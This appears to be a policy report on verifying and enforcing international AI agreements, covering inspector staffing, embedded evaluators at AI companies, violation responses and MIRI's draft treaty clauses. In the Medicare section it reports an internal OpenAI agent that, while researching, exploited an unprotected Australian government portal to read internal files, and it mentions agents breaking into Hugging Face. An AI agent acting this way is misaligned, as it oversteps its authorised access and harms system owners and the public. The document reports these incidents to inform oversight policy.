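When rival states inspect each other, everyone knows whom the inspectors work for. The Soviet Union could assume that the Americans at Votkinsk would tell their government everything they saw, and it planned its escorts and covers accordingly. An international inspector promises to take no instructions from any government, but the host may still suspect that the inspector is passing information to one.

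The suspicion has sometimes been justified. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s borrowed many of its experts from governments, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees. The new body was more clearly independent but could not borrow specialists as easily. An AI agency that relied on loaned engineers because of the pay gap would face the same trade-off.

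International bodies struggle to vet staff because they have no police or intelligence services of their own. The agency would have to ask the Chinese government whether a Chinese applicant had worked for Chinese intelligence, and the American government whether an American applicant had worked for the National Security Agency. China's intelligence law obliges citizens to assist its intelligence services, so American officials would probably distrust even a Chinese inspector with a clean record. Host countries would therefore want the right to refuse individual inspectors, as they have under IAEA safeguards.

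Inspectors could also be loyal to a company. An engineer who owns shares in one developer has a financial reason to be hard on its competitors, and one who remembers a rival's training method could sell the idea without stealing any files. The agency could ban inspectors from owning such shares, keep them from inspecting past employers, and have people with different nationalities and careers check each other's work, but a host still could not verify what an inspector remembers.

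### How many inspectors an agency would need

The number of inspectors depends mainly on how many sites have permanent staff and whether anyone works there at night. The table compares a modest agency with a demanding one. All the inputs are assumptions, since the number of sites would depend on the threshold governments chose.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites with resident inspectors | 50 | 200 |
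| Inspectors on duty at each | 2, on weekdays | 2, day and night |
| Staff needed to keep one post filled | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| **Resident inspectors** | **120** | **2,120** |
| Smaller sites that inspectors visit | 500 | 2,000 |
| Visits to each per year | 1 | 2 |
| Person-days per visit, including travel | 12 | 20 |
| **Visiting inspectors** | **60** | **800** |
| **All inspectors** | **180** | **2,920** |
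| Total staff, with one analyst or support worker per inspector | 360 | 5,840 |

If an inspector works 220 days a year, staffing a post on all 260 weekdays takes about 1.2 people. Staffing it around the clock takes 5.3, because a year has 8,760 hours and an inspector working seven and a half hours a day covers 1,650 of them. Visiting inspectors spend 100 days a year in the field and the rest on training, reports and preparation. In the low case, 500 visits of 12 person-days each take 6,000 days in the field, which requires 60 inspectors.

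The low case needs fewer inspectors than the IAEA had for safeguards in the early 2020s, and the high case needs about ten times as many. Night shifts account for more than half of the high figure. If cameras and network taps could replace the night shifts, 480 resident inspectors would be enough instead of 2,120. At Votkinsk, up to 30 people monitored a single factory, and at that ratio 200 data centres would need 6,000.

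If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the low case would cost $90 million and the high case about $1.5 billion. Even the high figure would be small for the governments and companies involved, compared with the price of a single large data centre. Recruiting the staff could take longer than securing the funding.

### Government institutes and independent evaluators

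Governments already employ some of these people at national AI safety and security institutes, and Belfield would build the international agency out of the network that connects them. Many of the institutes' staff already have security clearances, and a government could lend them to the agency without raising its civil service salaries.

But the institutes' staff mostly know how to test models, which is a different job from checking chips or cables. China was not a member of the network when Belfield wrote in 2024. If an institute lent ten of its best testers to an agency, its own government would have to do without them.

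Independent organisations also test AI models, and two of them took part in the closest thing so far to a post-incident inspection. Two researchers from METR, an American nonprofit, and one from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited them for two days, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

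The three investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An inspectorate could use AI agents to sort millions of records, but it would need enough people to check the results, especially if the company under inspection supplied the agents.

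METR and Redwood stood by their findings. They also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. Treaty inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded" evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, except that the company chooses them and can end the arrangement.

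Evaluators soon set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose more than 100 signatories asked for full editorial control and said that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. On the same day, 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than four times the cost of the low-case agency.

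The next dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over this because they feared exposing trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all its negotiations.

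Anthropic then went furthest, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members have company computers and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. An international agency could similarly keep one country's secrets from inspectors assigned to another.

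OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Assess the risks of models and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Look for models that covertly work against their developers | Substantive interviews only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is told first |
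| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks from early December | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access still subject to agreement |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo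 establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The pilots still have value. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's commitment.

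Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, although it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners have legal powers and are not chosen by the bank. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI study models and safety practices, so they gain little experience of counting chips or finding undeclared data centres. The two teams whose size is public have 12 members in total, about 7% of the inspectors that even the low-case agency would need.

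## Responding to a violation of an AI agreement

Researchers have written much more about detecting violations of an AI agreement than about responding to them. Scher and Thiergart, for example, leave enforcement out of their study. Governments can learn from one recent case, although no treaty covered it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the public heard about it more than three months later.

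### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found that the portal's public page passed instructions to the server without requiring a password, and used this to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

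| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
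| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia had not noticed it. At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to report it because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now report incidents even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the company had just told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

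The delays had different causes. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and another nine while officials checked the report and passed it up to the prime minister's office. A legal duty to report within, say, three days would have removed most of the second delay. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI supports it. But only better monitoring, by the company or the website's owner, could have shortened the first delay.

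### Who broke the rules

If an AI agency's inspectors found chips doing undeclared work, they often would not know why at first. A technician may have forgotten to log the work, a company may have hidden it from its government, or the government may have ordered it. The right response depends on which of these happened.

| What happened | Suitable first response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
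| Error, such as wrong serial numbers in a register | A deadline for correcting it, and more frequent checks | The same error keeps recurring |
| A company's breach | The host government stops the work, punishes the company and lets the agency confirm that the work has stopped | The government protects the company |
| A state's breach | A formal finding, added monitoring and loss of chips | The government continues or hides the work |
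| Refusal of access | A short deadline, with the chips switched off in the meantime | The deadline passes |

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to distinguish a company's violation from a state's. A cloud provider or host government can usually detect a violation sooner than an international agency. If a provider promptly reports a customer's banned training run, the customer is probably to blame. If the provider says nothing, it may be complicit. If the provider told its government and the government didn't report it, suspicion falls on the government.

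The Medicare case shows a weakness in this test. OpenAI failed to report the breach for up to 54 days because it didn't know about it, which was careless but not a sign of complicity. The agency would have to establish when a company or government learned of a violation, and might need access to internal emails to do so.

Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI would require each government to have a domestic agency with the power to punish companies and researchers who did restricted research. This is the natural way to deal with a company's breach. International inspectors would then mainly have to check that the punishment was real and the work had stopped.

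A treaty needs a separate rule for hosts that refuse access, because inspectors may never learn what the host was hiding. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can either presume that a refusal indicates a violation or define the refusal itself as a violation. Defining it as a violation is fairer, because nobody has to guess what was in the building.

Punishing refusals would also make them more informative. In the earlier smelter example, American analysts thought there was a 10% chance that the smelter hid a data centre, and a refusal raised this only to 18%, because innocent governments refused half the time. If a penalty led innocent governments to refuse only one time in ten, while guilty ones still always refused, a refusal would raise the chance to about 53% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1)).

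### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Much of an agency's evidence would be inconclusive, such as a vague tip or a rerun that doesn't quite match. In an appendix to their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues list five responses, from mild to severe:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides can deal with small problems before they become public disputes.
2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** Inspectors check more chips, interview more employees or repeat more of the computing work there. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant measure its whole inventory again.
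3. **Use more intrusive methods.** A test that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" could reveal more detail. People could also read the operator's confidential records, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors reading its code.
4. **Order a pause.** The operator switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The other governments could apply a reduced penalty, or the full one with a certain probability.

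A pause stops any violation on the declared chips but does not affect chips in an undeclared building. It is also expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, a pause would cost a data centre with 100,000 H100s about $4.8 million a day.

Baker and colleagues set no thresholds or deadlines for moving from one step to the next. If a treaty also set none, governments could argue over every case, as they did for years over Iran. They could instead agree on thresholds and deadlines in advance.

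At the data centre where inspectors rerun 3,000 of a million log entries each month, about three fail to match for innocent reasons. The parties could agree that eight or more mismatches trigger an investigation. In any month, about 1.2% of honest sites, or six in 500, would reach eight by chance. An operator that falsified 1,000 entries a month would average six mismatches and reach eight in about one month in four. Over six months, it would have an 83% chance of triggering at least one investigation.

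Investigators could then rerun 30,000 entries. An honest site would average 30 mismatches and the cheating one 60. If the threshold for a formal accusation were 45 mismatches, fewer than 1% of honest sites would reach it, compared with about 98% of sites cheating on this scale. Rerunning this many entries would take ten times as many trusted computers as the usual check, or ten times as long, so the agency could do it at only a few sites.

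Fixed thresholds also help a cheater plan. An operator that falsified only 200 entries a month would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, and could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 months. In that time, inspectors would expect 72 mismatches instead of 60, a difference that proves very little. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter slow cheating, in which many ambiguous violations add up to a serious one. But these penalties would also fall on some innocent operators, so the agency should probably use them only after an inconclusive investigation.

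### The Montreal Protocol and CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a much gentler procedure. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), any member can send the secretariat a complaint with supporting evidence. The accused government normally has three months to reply. The case then goes to a committee of ten countries, which usually meets twice a year and looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can gather information in a country only at that country's invitation. Governments involved in a case cannot help write the recommendations on it. All the treaty's members decide together what to do.

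For violations of the Montreal Protocol, UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* starts with aid, including money, training and technology. Cautions come next, followed by suspension of rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals it controls. Governments can also report themselves, and are more likely to do so if they expect help. In 2025 Israel told the treaty's Implementation Committee that it had exceeded its limit for one group of chemicals the year before and was working on a plan to comply, according to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

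A harder test came with CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Production was supposed to have ended by 2010. But from 2013, measurements at remote sites around the world showed that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than before. Scientists announced in 2018 that someone was probably making the gas again. With wind data and measurements from two stations in East Asia, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, gives these estimates:

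| Period | Global emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure partly to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Some foam makers said they bought from illegal producers because a legal substitute had become scarcer and more expensive (Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*). China investigated 19 foam companies after a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), published its own findings. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, Chinese officials found CFC-11 at one company, cleared 12 and were still investigating six. They also uncovered two illegal producers. UNEP says the ozone treaty's members responded by reminding one another of their reporting duties and asking the scientific panels for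 more information.

Emissions then fell quickly, but it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that "perhaps" prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Eastern China accounted for about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global drop, and nobody has identified the source of the rest. EIA complains in *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* that the violations Chinese officials reported did not explain the scale of the emissions. In 2025, members were still discussing gaps in the procedure.

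An AI agency could use this approach for errors and some breaches by companies. If a country with few experts missed the deadline for registering its chips, sending technicians and money would probably achieve more than imposing sanctions. But the CFC-11 violation was easier to detect, because the wind carried evidence to instruments outside China, whereas a hidden training run leaves no such trace. It was also easier to stop, because the Chinese government had little to gain from illegal foam and could crack down on the companies without giving up anything important.

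### Article XI: clarification and findings

MIRI's draft agreement sets deadlines in days, while the Montreal Protocol allows months. Under Article XI of the draft, a government with a concern notifies the accused government, the director-general and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Five days is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification, and Scher and colleagues think even that may be too long.

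In five days, a large data centre with 100,000 chips could complete 43 training runs at the draft's limit, while a hidden site with 1,000 chips would get less than halfway through one. For declared sites, the draft has a faster remedy in Article VII, which requires operators to switch off chips whenever the agency cannot verify what the chips are doing. The agency doesn't have to prove a violation first, so delay hurts the operator more than the inspectors.

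If the clarification does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Council. The Council can ask the agency for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and consider a challenge inspection. If it then finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or further limits on AI work
- make the country give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which can include force.

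The Council can use these measures against banned training, against a government that punishes whistleblowers, and against anyone who reveals a whistleblower's identity without authority. It doesn't have to start with the mildest measure, and the article does not assign measures to particular violations. Negotiators could add a schedule that does, for example with more monitoring for a late declaration and surrender of chips for a hidden cluster.

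The bigger gap, which also affects challenge inspections, is that the United States and China could each block a finding against itself if the Council needs consensus to find a violation, as it does for its other main decisions. The Montreal Protocol bars governments from helping to write recommendations on their own cases. A similar rule would partly solve this problem, but neither country seems likely to accept it.

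### Cutting off chips and trade

AI agreements could use penalties that nuclear and chemical treaties lack, because developers need a steady supply of chips that only a few companies can make. MIRI's draft already bars sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives governments a reason to join. An agency could extend the ban to members that break the rules.

An embargo works slowly, however. It stops a country from buying new chips but leaves it the ones it has, which remain useful for several years. With 100,000 H100s, a government could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, probably before it felt the shortage. Making it surrender chips would work faster. Scher and Thiergart think enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. Taking away 99% of the 100,000 H100s would do that. But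 a government that had hidden some of its chips would give up only the ones it had declared.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests penalties that work through the chips. A chip could stop after a certain amount of computing unless its owner installed a new licence, and the agency would refuse licences to violators. Engineers have not yet built chips secure enough for this. A licence would also have to expire within 2.8 hours to prevent 100,000 chips from completing even one run at MIRI's limit. So licences would be better for punishing violations than for preventing them.

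These tools would also be open to abuse, since whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI services. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any use of them, although this could give the violator's allies a veto.

Both kinds of penalty would work best against countries that import their chips. NVIDIA is an American company, so an embargo on its products would hardly hurt the United States. China already faces American chip controls, so a threat to cut off sales would have less effect on it than on Brazil or Saudi Arabia. Wider trade sanctions could hurt either the United States or China, but would also hurt every country that imposed them.

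Washington and Beijing could punish each other's violations more simply by no longer complying themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an agreement that relies on the threat of this response. The 2025 paper proposes secure devices on AI chips that would let countries verify one another's compliance but not stop a violation. If one country cheated, the others would probably stop complying and verifying too, which would put them all in more danger. The threat might deter a large violation, but it wouldn't be credible as a response to a minor one, such as a missing log entry.

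All these penalties will weaken if training becomes cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level, measured in FLOP or a similar unit, at which a policy stops working. An embargo could reach that point when a developer can do dangerous training on old or smuggled chips.

### Article XII: Protective Actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets any member take necessary and proportionate action to stop a state or group if there is "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The action can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and the target doesn't have to be a member.

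Except in emergencies, governments should use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping at the start of the attack or as soon as security permits. It must stop once the coalition confirms that the dangerous work has ended or the hardware has been surrendered or destroyed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these terms. The Council reviews each attack and can respond to an abuse with the same measures it uses for other violations.

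Scher and colleagues admit that most agreements leave such threats unspoken, but they want theirs in writing because they consider deterrence essential, especially against leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. Those leaders are less likely to miscalculate if they know exactly what will provoke an attack. Scher and colleagues also argue that no treaty can stop governments from defending themselves, so written terms at least allow limits and a review. Israel and the United States bombed Iran without any such clause, and no treaty required them to say when they would stop.

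But the clause could also make an attack on disputed evidence easier to justify. The article sets no standard for how strong "credible" evidence must be, and a single government can decide that it has enough. The Council reviews the action, but the government does not need its approval beforehand. If the attacker is the United States or China, it may be able to block a finding that it acted wrongly.

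Evidence of what a government "imminently intends" to do will be especially weak. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the RAND paper, calls this kind of difficulty a "last mile problem" in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Iran's enrichment was well documented, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Brundage expects similar disputes over AI, such as whether a company has secretly switched off a safety feature. Inspectors could agree on how many chips a building holds and still not know what its owner plans to do with them.

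Time pressure makes this worse. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks a dangerous step in AI might take months, but could conceivably take hours or minutes. Scher and colleagues hope Article XI is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack, but a government that feared it had only hours would probably not wait.

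The draft's low training limit adds another risk, because any unauthorised run above it counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the resulting model would not be dangerous. Bombing a data centre over one such run would be hard to defend as proportionate, but the clause gives an attacker a legal argument for doing it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by allowing force only against much larger runs and requiring the agency's technical staff to publish an assessment first, unless the attack was too urgent to wait for one.

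The clause would deter a small country far more than it would deter either founder, China or the United States. A non-member has not promised not to retaliate, and either founder would be unlikely to keep such a promise after missiles hit its data centres. Both have nuclear weapons, so each would have to weigh the danger of an uncertain training run against the danger of war.
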